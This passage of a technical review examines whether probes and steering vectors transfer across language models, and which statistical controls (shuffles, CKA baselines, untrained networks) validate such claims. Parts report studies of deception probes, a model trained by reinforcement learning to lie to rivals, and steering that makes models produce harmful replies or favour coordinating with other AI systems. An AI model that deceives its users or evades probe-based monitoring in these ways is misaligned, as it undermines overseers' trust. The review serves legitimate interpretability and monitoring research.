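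They did not repeat the source selection with related models excluded, so no version of the headline 85.0 percent for safety excludes them. The mathematics group doesn't need this correction because its four models come from four families, and neither do the trivia results on OLMo-3, Gemma-3 and GPT-OSS-20B, because none of those models had a sibling among the sources.

These results rule out the simplest ancestry explanation, that the probes transfer only between models from the same named family. Models from different families can still share web text, synthetic data or a teacher model, and the experiments did not control for any of these.

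### Behavioural directions and the Gemma exception

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, chose one model from each of five families: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B. All five are transformers without mixture-of-experts layers. Kim and Han studied ten contrasts, which they call behavioural axes, such as harmful versus harmless requests or positive versus negative sentiment. For every contrast, they took 100 prompts of each kind and subtracted the average hidden state of one set from that of the other. They then described this direction by its cosine similarities with 300 anchors from general benchmarks.

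Directions for the same contrast were similar across Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi (average cosine 0.79), but much less so between Gemma and those four (0.19). Kim and Han trained probes on four families and tested them on the fifth. The average AUROC was 0.95 when the fifth was Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi, and 0.74 when it was Gemma. In a harder test, they also used probes to identify which of the ten contrasts a prompt belonged to. Accuracy averaged 0.83 for the other four families and 0.16 for Gemma, compared with 0.10 for guessing.

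Some of the high scores may reflect the choice of datasets more than a shared concept. For toxicity, the positive examples were online comments and the negative examples were news stories, so a probe could succeed by telling the two sources apart. The AUROC for toxicity was 1.00 across the four aligned families. When positive and negative examples came from the same dataset, scores ranged from 0.77 for emotion to 1.00 for sycophancy.

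Kim and Han don't identify why Gemma lies apart from the cluster, but size is an unlikely cause, because Gemma-2-2B lies apart too. The mismatch varies with the property. For mathematics, Gemma's direction had a cosine of 0.62 or 0.63 with each of the others, and the transferred probe scored 0.97. For science and factual questions, the cosines were slightly negative, and the science probe scored only 0.56.

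The choice of layers explains part of the gap. Kim and Han had chosen each model's layer to maximize agreement between families, which relies on labelled prompts from the target. When they instead read every model at five eighths of its depth, the average AUROC hardly changed, but accuracy on the ten-way test rose from 0.70 to 0.74 across the five families and its spread shrank by a third. If Gemma was still the only outlier, its accuracy must have risen from 0.16 to nearly 0.4. Gemma's layer was the same in both versions, so the gain came from reading the source models at different layers.

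Gemma also worked much better as a source than as a target. Probes trained on Gemma alone reached an average AUROC of 0.92 on Mistral, close to the 0.94 to 0.95 of probes from Llama, Qwen or Phi, so Gemma-2 must have a good deal in common with the other families. The later Gemma-3-12B was one of the better targets for trivia probes in Bakker and Louizos's experiments. Gemma-2 seems to differ in some feature of its hidden states that disrupts anchor coordinates. Since all five models are ordinary transformers, this exception is little evidence about the effect of architecture.

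Kim and Han then tested the claim about function by averaging the directions from the other four families, converting the result into Mistral's hidden space and adding it while Mistral generated text. Switching from steering strongly against refusal to steering strongly towards it raised the refusal rate by 22 percentage points, compared with 31 points for Mistral's own direction and 3 for a random one. For sentiment and emotion, the imported direction had a little under half the effect of Mistral's own. For mathematics and social bias, neither direction had a consistent effect.

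### A deception probe and the length of the prompt

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) trained deception probes on three small transformers from different families: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. The models either answered 24 factual questions plainly or gave false answers because the prompt set up a fictional game in which the truth was different. With 48 neutral anchors, probes from one family separated lies from honest answers in another with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.98, averaging 0.933.

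The prompts for lying were longer than the plain questions, so Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler until the lengths matched. Probes moved between Qwen and SmolLM2 still reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer involving Phi-3 fell sharply or reversed. The Qwen probe's AUROC on Phi-3 dropped from 0.96 to nearly 0, which means the probe still separated the two groups but ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies.

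The reversal may have occurred because the original probe relied on length, or because the filler disturbed Phi-3. Nyoma favours neither explanation, but notes that padding left Phi-3's honest and deceptive states much further apart than those of the other two models (a distance of 0.35, compared with about 0.10). Until a better control separates these explanations, the average of 0.933 is not good evidence about Phi-3, and the well-supported result is transfer between two of the three families.

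It is unclear what the probes detect, because every lie followed an instruction to play along with a fiction and every honest answer followed a direct question. Nyoma addressed this by training probes on one kind of instruction and testing them on another, in which the model had to bluff to win a game. The average AUROC was 0.821 when both the instruction and the model family changed. The probes are therefore less likely to depend on a particular phrase, but both kinds of prompt ask for a falsehood. The probes might detect that request in the text without detecting anything about the model's intent to deceive.

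Nyoma also tried adding and subtracting the deception direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model it came from. Adding it turned none of eight honest answers into a plausible lie, and subtracting it turned none of eight lies into the truth. The shared direction is useful for classification, but there is no sign that it controls lying, even in its original model.

### Concept vectors that a map can reproduce exactly

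Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, transferred steering vectors rather than probes between the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. All three models are transformers, and the two Llamas share a developer. For each of eleven concepts, including harmfulness, happiness and sycophancy, they extracted a vector from one model, used a least-squares map to transfer it to another, and added it to the second model's hidden states.

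The transferred vectors worked about as well as the target model's own. Without steering, Llama-2 produced no harmful replies to the test prompts. It produced them 96 percent of the time when steered with either its own harmfulness vector or Qwen2's. In a test of willingness to coordinate with other AI systems, Llama-2's own vector raised the probability of the relevant answer from 30.1 to 75.2 percent, and Qwen2's raised it to 73.1 percent.

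Such close agreement is less surprising than it looks, because Huang and colleagues fitted the map on the same texts that defined the concept. Let the rows of S and T be the source's and target's hidden states for those texts, and let V be the map from source to target, so that SV is as close as possible to T. For seven of the concepts, the steering vector is the average difference between positive and negative texts. It can be written as aS, where a is a row of weights, positive for the positive texts and negative for the others. The carried vector is then

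(aS)V = a(SV) ≈ aT,

and aT is the target's own steering vector. If there are fewer texts than numbers in the source's hidden state, and no text's hidden state is a combination of the others, least squares fits every text perfectly. The two vectors are then identical. This would happen even if the two models represented the concept in unrelated ways.

Huang and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by fitting the map on texts about one concept and using it to transfer the vector for another. They found that a single map generalizes across concepts, which is evidence of shared structure beyond the fitted examples. They also transferred vectors from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to Qwen2-7B, a related model. None of the comparisons involved a different kind of architecture.

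### What happens between relatives

Transfer within a family is a useful baseline because the models share a design and usually their training text. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of different-sized models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families. They fitted a linear map with an offset in each direction, with a penalty that encouraged the two maps to undo each other. Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia-70M and applied to mapped hidden states from Pythia-160M was about as accurate as one trained on Pythia-160M itself.

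The maps did not preserve everything the models use. Chen and colleagues ran the first part of a smaller model, mapped its hidden states into the larger one and ran the rest of the larger model. The larger model's prediction loss was 27 percent higher than normal for the Pythia pair, 11 percent higher for GPT-2 and 39 percent higher for Gemma-2. Much of that increase reflects the limits of the smaller model, whose early layers did the initial processing. Steering also transferred less evenly than probes did on average. Vectors that make Gemma-2-2B reply in a given language worked almost fully in Gemma-2-9B for some languages and hardly at all for others.

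In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) gave Pythia-160M questions that take several steps of reasoning, mapped its hidden states into Pythia-410M and checked whether they helped the larger model answer. The mapped and real hidden states had an average cosine similarity of about 0.97. But adding the mapped states at low strength made no clear difference, and substituting them for the larger model's own made its answers worse. Rescaling them to the usual length did not help. Average cosine similarity can be high even if the map loses the small component that carries an intermediate result. The smaller model may also have had little useful reasoning to transfer.

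Transfer between closely related models can fail functional tests in other ways. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports that six directions for reasoning habits, such as restating the problem, were taken from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and applied to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Four had no detectable correlation with how often the second model showed the habit. The highest correlation was only 0.16, for breaking a problem into subgoals. Steering with the four main directions at nine strengths produced no consistent change in accuracy, length or habits.

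An informal test on models of one to three billion parameters compared transfer within and between families more directly, using maps fitted on 10,000 passages of general text. A probe that separates sports news from other news reached 97 percent accuracy when moved from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B, against 98.6 percent for a probe trained on the 3B model itself. The same kind of probe reached only 71 percent when moved from Gemma-2-2B to Qwen2.5-1.5B. Between those two models, a toxicity probe reached 64 percent and a sentiment probe stayed around 50 percent, which is chance. The test used only one pair of models within a family and one pair across families, and the two Llama models share a tokenizer as well as a family.

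That gap between related and unrelated models is far wider than the four-point AUROC gap in Bakker and Louizos's safety results. Model size may account for some of the difference. The reference texts may also contribute, because Bakker and Louizos drew their anchors from the task's own training data, while the informal test used the stricter procedure of fitting its maps on unrelated text. A test that varied the reference texts while keeping the models fixed could settle how much each factor matters.

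### What predicts failure

In these studies, the best predictor of how well a probe transfers is the target model's own accuracy on the task. For each of the six models on each of six sets of trivia questions, Bakker and Louizos compared the model's accuracy with the average AUROC of the correct-answer probes transferred to it. The rank correlation over the 36 combinations was 0.976. On two-option TruthfulQA, Llama-3.2-3B had both the lowest accuracy, at 55.8 percent, and the lowest score for transferred probes.

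Transfer between Llama models of different sizes followed the same pattern. On MMLU questions, a probe from the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.505 on the 1-billion-parameter model, whose native probe reached only 0.682. In the other direction, the small model's probe scored 0.948 on the large model, close to the native probe's 0.960.

The small model's probe did far better on the large model than on the model it came from. Bakker and Louizos suggest that features the small model uses remain predictive in larger ones, while large models represent distinctions that the small one lacks or encodes differently. Their experiments leave open a simpler explanation, which is that the transferred probes may mainly detect which option the target is about to choose. Such a probe would appear to detect correct answers very well on a model that is usually right, and would fall towards chance on a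 model that is usually guessing. This would explain the correlation with accuracy, the failure on Llama-3.2-3B and the success of the small model's probe on the large model.

One could check this by scoring the probes only on questions the target gets wrong. On these questions, a probe that detects the correct answer should stay above 0.5, whereas one that detects the model's choice should fall below it.

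In related work on steering, *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) reports that directions that improve a model's abilities transfer best when the target model already shows a weak form of the ability. Whatever the mechanism, a transferred direction seems to depend on something already present in the target.

Rare labels are a second warning sign, partly because they make the score unreliable. In the safety tests of Bakker and Louizos, only 1.0 to 4.8 percent of the BeaverTails replies from the three outside models were unsafe, or roughly two to ten in a test set of 200. With three unsafe replies, moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom changes the AUROC by a third. The standard error for GPT-OSS-20B was therefore high, at 0.126. Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, though, because native probes scored 0.852 on the same model and dataset. More unsafe examples in the source don't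 guarantee a better probe, either. Mistral-7B had the highest share of unsafe BeaverTails replies among the six original models and was the worst source.

Poor anchor coverage is a weaker predictor of failure. Bakker and Louizos trained safety probes on either Toxic-chat or BeaverTails and tested them on the other, keeping the anchors from the training dataset. When they also changed the model, selected probes reached an AUROC of 0.796 from Toxic-chat to BeaverTails but only 0.651 in the opposite direction. Test examples in the harder direction were slightly further from their nearest anchor (1.209 radians compared with 1.182), which may help explain the lower score. Mixing anchors from both datasets narrowed the gap between the two directions but did not raise the average AUROC, which fell from 0.750 to 0.704 with selected sources.

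General similarity between two models predicted probe transfer poorly. Bakker and Louizos measured how well the distances among the anchors agreed between each pair of models, and the rank correlation between this agreement and the AUROC of safety probes was 0.146. CKA did not predict transfer reliably either. A probe depends on a single direction, which can differ even between models that are similar overall.

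## Controls for chance, surface text and untrained networks

A probe can score well on a new model by luck, or because the label is obvious from the wording of the prompts. Neither reason has anything to do with what the two models learned, so a tester should rule out both before asking how the models are related, starting with the easiest checks.

### Shuffled labels and shuffled pairs

The chance level of an AUROC is 0.5, but scores from small test sets scatter widely around it. If a probe gives random scores to n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples, the standard deviation of its AUROC is

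√((n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋)).

If a probe guesses at random, its AUROC averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.04 when the test set has 100 examples of each kind. With 3 positives and 197 negatives, roughly as in some of Bakker and Louizos's safety tests, the standard deviation is 0.17, and the probe would score above 0.65 about one time in five.

Real transferred probes can scatter even more, as the ones copied between Llama and Mistral did, because an arbitrary direction in the target model may happen to follow the topic or length of the texts. Shuffling the test labels does not reveal this, because it only shows how a direction with no relation to the label would score. A better control breaks one link in the procedure and repeats everything else:

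- Shuffle the labels before training the source probe, then carry the probe across and score it against the true labels.
- Keep the true labels, but shuffle which source text goes with which target text before fitting the alignment map. With anchor coordinates, shuffle which anchor is which.

A few hundred repetitions give the range of scores that the method produces when there is nothing to transfer.

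The shuffle has to be complete. In Bakker and Louizos's anchor-matching test, only about a fifth of the matches were right, yet probes transferred through them kept more than 90 percent of their AUROC. Many of the wrong matches were probably similar texts, so the probes could still use the broad layout of the anchors. (That is a share of the whole AUROC, so the retained signal may have been lower.)

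Accuracy needs a different baseline from AUROC. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, trained probes to predict whether one model would answer a question correctly, then tested them on other models. The probes were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent after label shuffling. But always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 percent of the time, so the gain over that baseline was about three percentage points.

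### Why unrelated models can look alike

Researchers often support a transfer result with a similarity score such as CKA. Its chance level is not zero, and it depends on the width of the models and the number of texts. Let X and Y hold two models' hidden states for the same n texts, one row per text, after subtracting the average row. Linear CKA is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Suppose the models have nothing in common, both have width d, and their hidden states are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in every direction. One can then treat every number in X and Y as an independent draw from a standard normal distribution.

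Each of the d² entries of XᵀY is a sum of n products of unrelated numbers. The sum is zero on average, but its square averages n, so the numerator is about nd². In XᵀX, each of the d diagonal entries is a sum of n squares, and the square of that sum averages n² + 2n. Each of the d(d − 1) other entries has a square that averages n. These add up to nd(n + d + 1), and the denominator is about the same, because both models have the same width. Therefore

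expected CKA ≈ nd² / (nd(n + d + 1)) = d / (n + d + 1).

Subtracting the average row effectively removes one text, which changes n to n − 1 and the result to d/(n + d). With a width of 4,096, two unrelated models would score 0.80 on 1,000 texts, 0.29 on 10,000 and 0.04 on 100,000.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a formula for the chance CKA score that also covers unequal widths. For 1,024 inputs and one random matrix of width 1,024, the formula predicts a score of 0.07 when the other matrix has width 10, and 0.71 when it has width 250,000. Ranking models of different sizes by CKA score may therefore partly rank them by width.

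Chance inflates CKA most when the sample is very small. Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.912 on the five questions that all 14 of their main models solved, and they note that the sample is small. With five inputs, unrelated isotropic data of width 2,048 would score above 0.99.

Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance level. An effective width, (Σλ)²/Σλ², then replaces d in the derivation, where the λs are the variances along the principal directions. If the effective width were 50, unrelated models would score only about 0.05 on 1,000 texts. No single formula gives the right baseline for every model and layer, so the tester has to measure it.

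Gröger and colleagues do this by keeping X fixed, shuffling the rows of Y and recomputing the score, typically 200 times. They take a threshold τ that only about 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed, and convert the observed score s into

calibrated score = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0).

If τ is 0.80, an observed CKA of 0.85 becomes 0.25, and anything below 0.80 becomes 0. On simulated unrelated data, the method's false positive rate was at most 5 percent.

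Debiased CKA leaves out each input's product with itself, which is the source of the inflation. Murphy and colleagues used both versions to compare image networks with magnetic recordings of brain activity. Ordinary CKA gave the same score whether or not the recordings were paired with the right images, while debiased CKA gave the shuffled recordings a score of zero. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports a similar fault in language models, where adding noise to the hidden states or shuffling the texts raised ordinary CKA. However, *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) reports that debiased CKA can be arbitrarily low for perfectly aligned systems when the experimenter samples only some of the inputs and some of the neurons. This is less of a concern for language models, because researchers can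 record their hidden states in full.

### The best of many layer pairs

Searching for the best-matching layers inflates the score further. For two models with M pairs of layers, Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected maximum under chance is at most

μ + Cσ√(log M),

where μ is the average chance score, σ measures its spread and C is a constant. A 32-layer and a 28-layer model have 896 pairs. If their chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about three standard deviations above the average. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but deeper models still get more chances at a high score.

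The shuffled runs have to include the search for the best layer pair, because correcting each pair separately does not account for the tester picking the highest-scoring one. In each shuffled run, Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to every layer of one model, recompute the scores for all the pairs and record the maximum. They then compare the real maximum with the shuffled ones. A tester who picks the layer pair with the best transferred AUROC needs the same correction.

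They used it to recheck the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, with 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 captioned images. The models' widths ranged from about a fifth of the number of images to eight times that number. Across that range, the chance CKA of isotropic data rises from 0.16 to 0.89, so larger models would have seemed to converge even if they had nothing in common.

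After calibration, most of the apparent convergence in global similarity disappeared. As with CKA, the correlation between language ability and a score based on Procrustes rotation fell, from 0.89 to 0.39. Agreement on nearest neighbours remained. Its chance level is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n items, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours in this test, regardless of width. The same items tended to be close together in different models, but the distances between them differed. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower form of convergence the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

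That result gives little reason to expect a probe to transfer in anchor coordinates, which depend on distances to both near and far anchors. But Bakker and Louizos's probes did transfer between language models in these coordinates, so two language models probably share more than neighbourhoods.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Beating a shuffled baseline shows only that two networks respond to the same texts in related ways. Networks with random weights can do that too, because prompts that share many tokens tend to get similar hidden states in almost any network. The next control therefore repeats the whole procedure, including the alignment and the choice of layers, with random weights in both architectures.

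Usama and Chang compared similarity scores for trained and untrained networks. They ran 800 questions from four benchmarks through 14 transformers of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, then through randomly initialized versions of them. The average CKA between two models was 0.864 for the untrained networks and 0.612 for the trained ones. The overlap between the models' sets of nearest neighbours was also higher without training, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

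The CKA figures are hard to interpret because Usama and Chang used ordinary CKA and give no score for shuffled questions. With 800 questions, unrelated isotropic data would score 0.72 at a width of 2,048 and 0.84 at 4,096. Their trained models scored 0.83 to 0.90 on subsets of about 200 questions, well above the 0.612 for all 800. The chance level also rises with fewer questions, though the layers may have differed as well. Training could lower CKA without making models less alike if it concentrates their variation in fewer directions, which reduces the chance level.

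The neighbour overlap is better evidence. Chance would give only about 0.01, so the untrained networks did organize the questions in similar ways. Since they had learned nothing, the similarity must come from the questions and from how transformers combine tokens. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models is architectural. Their experiment doesn't show how much of it is specific to transformers, because they tested only transformers. An untrained Mamba model might organize the questions in much the same way, which would mean the similarity comes from the input rather than the architecture.

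Training could replace the similarity between randomly initialized models with a smaller amount of learned similarity. The trained and untrained scores can't show whether this happened or whether some of the initial similarity survived, so subtracting the untrained score from the trained one is not a valid way to measure what the models learned.

A natural control for probe transfer is the transferred AUROC between two untrained networks. If a harmfulness probe reaches 0.70 in this control, a score of 0.75 between trained models is weak evidence of a shared learned concept. A probe for the truth of obscure facts should stay near 0.5 between untrained networks, because random weights contain no facts.

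### Labels that the text gives away

Another control measures how well the text alone predicts the label, without using the networks. Prompt length should be checked first, since it alone cast doubt on part of Rift's deception results. A fuller check trains a classifier on counts of words or short character sequences, using the same training and test sets as the probe.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos ran both checks on probes for harmful requests. The training data came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that uses alarming words in both groups. For example, it pairs a question about killing a Python process with one about killing a person. Prompt length alone scored 0.508, word counts scored 0.679, and the best text-only classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, scored 0.728.

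Tsatsos also tested the classifiers on OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and benign ones that sound harmful. The table compares the text-only classifier with native probes on four base models. The last column gives the share of benign prompts that each probe flagged at its default threshold.

| Classifier | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |
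| Qwen2.5-Math-7B probe | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B probe | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B probe | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B probe | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |

On XSTest, the probes clearly picked up more than wording, but on OR-Bench the Llama probe's advantage was only 0.03. The probes flagged at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions, so their false alarms came mainly from prompts that sounded dangerous. When Tsatsos applied the same probes to distilled versions of the models, the probes flagged 38 to 68 percent of the benign OR-Bench prompts, so the sensitivity to alarming language had transferred too.

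A probe can also score well by detecting a prompt's category. If most of the unsafe prompts concern weapons and most of the safe ones concern cooking, a probe that detects only topic will appear to detect harm. To control for this, Tsatsos sorted XSTest's 18 prompt types into eight groups, keeping each safe type with its unsafe counterpart, and always tested the probe on a group it had not trained on. Similarity scores need a related control when the texts come from several benchmarks, since two models may look alike merely because both separate the benchmarks. For grouped data, Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling only within groups, which keeps the differences between groups in the baseline.

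The embedding layer is another useful check because each token's vector there depends only on the token itself. A probe trained on the average of these vectors can use only which tokens appear in the text. Averaging matters because formatted prompts often all end in the same token, in which case the last token's embedding is identical for every question and there is no variation to compare. This probably explains why Usama and Chang, who used only the last token's embedding, found a CKA of 0.000 between models, since even unrelated vectors of these widths would normally score well above zero on 800 questions. They attribute the result to different tokenizers and infer that similarity emerges through learned transformations.

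Beating these baselines shows, unsurprisingly, that a model understands text better than a word counter does. Whether a request is harmful or a statement is true is a property of the text that any competent reader can work out. If the label is such a property, models will appear to share a representation of it simply because they all understand the text. That may be enough for a developer who wants a portable filter for harmful requests, but it is not evidence that the models represent their own states in similar ways, such as whether they know an answer or intend to deceive.

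### Questions on which the models differ

A test for a shared representation of a model's own state needs inputs on which the source and target behave differently. Suppose two models each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly, and both are right on 40 and both wrong on 40. Suppose also that a probe perfectly predicts, from the question alone, whether the source model will succeed. The probe would score 0.80 at predicting the target's success, although it contains no information about the target's state. It would score 0 on the 20 questions where only one of the models is right.

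In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and found that two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematics problems. They trained probes to predict whether one model would answer correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model reading the same question. The other models included Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which doesn't answer questions.

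On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave little or no advantage. On the questions where the two models differed, they predicted better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but the improvement was small, closing about 5 percent of the gap between the best other model's AUROC and a perfect score. In mathematics they gave no advantage even on these questions. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on factual questions depends partly on which facts each model has learned, whereas success in mathematics depends on how hard the problem is, which any capable model can estimate.

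These probes were newly trained on the target's outcomes, but the same confusion can affect the transfer of fixed probes. This possibility weakens Bakker and Louizos's result for mathematics. Their probes had access to the opening of each model's own solution as well as the question, but they may still have detected mainly that a problem was easy, since all the models attempted the same problems. For the safety probes, the informative cases are prompts to which one model gave a safe reply and the other an unsafe one. The text-only classifier should then have access to the target's reply as well as the prompt, because the probe does.

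A fixed probe is easy to interpret on items where the source and target models have opposite outcomes. An AUROC above 0.5 means the probe tracks the target's outcomes, and one below 0.5 means it still tracks the source's. The tester should train the probe on all the data and use the disagreements only for scoring. Ashuach and colleagues warn that a probe trained only on disagreements could predict one model's success by detecting the other's failure. Scoring only on disagreements makes the test set smaller and harder. In their set of 1,000 school mathematics problems, each pair of models differed on only 142 to 216.

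### One probe with two meanings

Even within one model, a probe's meaning is ambiguous if two labels always coincide in its training data. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this with a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the true bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival.

| Who asks | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
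| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

If a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are identical labels. A probe for one is exactly the same as a probe for the other, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. With rivals, the labels are opposites. Swapping the positive and negative examples turns every pair that the probe ranked correctly into one that it ranked wrongly, so

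AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. The model answered with letters whose meanings changed on every trial, so a probe could not succeed by detecting a particular letter. At the last layer, truth probes trained on allies scored an average of 0.006 on rivals. Probes trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the truth could still be read from them, and the low score does not show that the model had learned to hide it.

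The second set of probes had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, so separating the labels may not account for the whole improvement. The prompt also states the bit, so the probes may be detecting a retained copy of it. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in deeper layers, which makes simple copying less likely, but no model lied reliably in that version.

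Each of these probes was trained and tested on a single model, but the same ambiguity applies to transfer between models. A truth probe trained on an honest model could score near 0 on a model that lies, even if both represent truth in the same way. It could also transfer perfectly between two honest models while detecting only the answer each is about to give, as the trivia probes may have done.

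Native probes can be ambiguous too, which affects the retained signal. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. Probes refitted on allies for each version scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rivals, while a single fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. On one version, both kinds of probe classified allies perfectly, yet the refitted probe scored 0.080 on rivals and the fixed one 0.986. A low retained signal may therefore mean that the native and transferred probes detect different things. Scoring both on items where the candidate labels disagree would show whether they do. A fixed probe can also do worse than refitted ones. When Jayabahu moved probes from the stated-bit game to the version in which the model had to infer the bit, one fell to 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

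## How shared ancestry could make a probe transfer

A probe that passes the controls for chance and wording may still transfer because the models share ancestry. Several kinds of shared ancestry could explain the transfer, and each leaves different evidence. Copying weights preserves raw coordinates, so a probe may work on the copy without a map between the two models. Sharing text or a teacher's outputs can preserve only relations among inputs, such as which statements lie close together.

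| Link between the models | What it passes on | What it can preserve | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | The network's parameters | Raw coordinates | A copied probe works without a map |
| A teacher's probabilities or hidden states | The teacher's judgement of each text, mistakes included | Relations among inputs | The students share errors that equally able models don't make |
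| Text written by one teacher | Facts, phrasing and word frequencies | Relations, less precisely | Transfer weakens when different teachers write the text |
| Overlapping web text | Facts, associations and errors on the shared pages | Relations | Transfer falls as the overlap falls |
| A tokenizer | The division of text into tokens | Matching token positions | Transfer falls when one model gets a new tokenizer |
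| Post-training data | Habits, such as refusing certain requests | Relations that involve those habits | Transfer is weaker between the base models |

### Inherited weights

Fine-tuning starts from a model's existing weights, so at first the hidden states are identical to the original model's. If training changes the weights only a little, the old probe will still separate the same texts. Pruning makes a model smaller by deleting some weights and leaving the rest in place. If it removes whole coordinates from the hidden state, the tester has to delete the corresponding entries from the probe.

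Copying the probe is therefore a quick first test for shared ancestry. If it works on many properties without a map, the models very probably share starting weights, because nothing in separate training would make two models use the same coordinates. Failure is weaker evidence, since long training can move the coordinates. Statistical tests on the weights can detect fainter traces of shared ancestry. Bakker and Louizos's copied probes scored at chance, which suggests that Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B do not share starting weights.

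Fine-tuning can also change the relations among inputs. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, compared models in two ways after rotating one to match the other. Pointwise similarity is the cosine between two models' vectors for the same input. Displacement similarity is the cosine between their steps from one input to another:

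cos(aᵢ − aⱼ, bᵢ − bⱼ).

Displacement similarity matters more than pointwise similarity for a probe's AUROC, because AUROC depends on how the scores rank, and the gap between two scores is w·(hᵢ − hⱼ). When Shang and colleagues fine-tuned an image model for ten epochs, pointwise similarity to the original changed by less than 0.05, but displacement similarity in the deep layers fell from 1.0 to 0.72. They refitted the rotation at every epoch, so the result does not measure how far the raw coordinates moved, but it does show that even a direct descendant can arrange its representations of the inputs differently from the original model.

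### Truth-reading heads in a model family

*The Truth Stays in the Family* is the most direct study of whether models inherit a truth-related property. It examines attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a transformer layer. For each head, the researchers trained a native probe to tell correct answers from false ones, given a passage or image that settles the question. The head's Truth Score is the probe's accuracy on held-out examples. The researchers then correlated the scores of heads in the same position in two models.

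One family consisted of Vicuna-7B and two models built from it that also take images as input, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, and the other of Qwen2.5-7B and two similar descendants. When base models and descendants were tested on comparable data, the correlations within a family ranged from about 0.77 to 0.98. When the datasets and kinds of input differed, Vicuna and its descendants still correlated at 0.51 to 0.64, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral-7B.

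Attention weights also differed much less between Vicuna and its descendants, by about 0.03 on average, than between Vicuna and Mistral, where the average difference was 1.01. The researchers argue that truth-reading heads survive fine-tuning because it mostly alters early layers, whereas 16 of the 20 best heads in LLaVA-1.5 lie in layers 10 to 31. But those 22 layers contain 69 percent of all the heads, so about 14 of the 20 would fall there by chance.

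The low correlation with Mistral is not good evidence that the two models represent truth differently. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so two models could have heads that encode truth equally well but sit in different positions. According to the appendix, the recordings were also taken after the step that mixes the heads' outputs. If that is right, each "head" is really a block of coordinates from the combined output. Agreement within a family would then show that fine-tuning preserves the raw coordinates, and disagreement between families would be expected even if both represented truth the same way up to a rotation.

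To allow for different coordinates, the researchers rotated Vicuna's probe weights to match Mistral's with the Procrustes method. They scored the rotated probes on Mistral and compared the results with Mistral's own Truth Scores. The correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.31, and the rank correlation from 0.05 to 0.31. They conclude that the two families partly share a representation of truthfulness but express it in different coordinates.

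That conclusion is plausible, but the test is weaker than fixed-probe transfer because the rotation was fitted to Mistral's native probe weights. Those weights came from labelled examples, so information about Mistral's labels entered the map. A control with shuffled heads would show how much of the rise the fitting alone could produce. Even at face value, a correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in Mistral's scores. Both models are transformers trained on large amounts of text, so the remaining similarity could come from their architecture, overlapping text or common structure in language.

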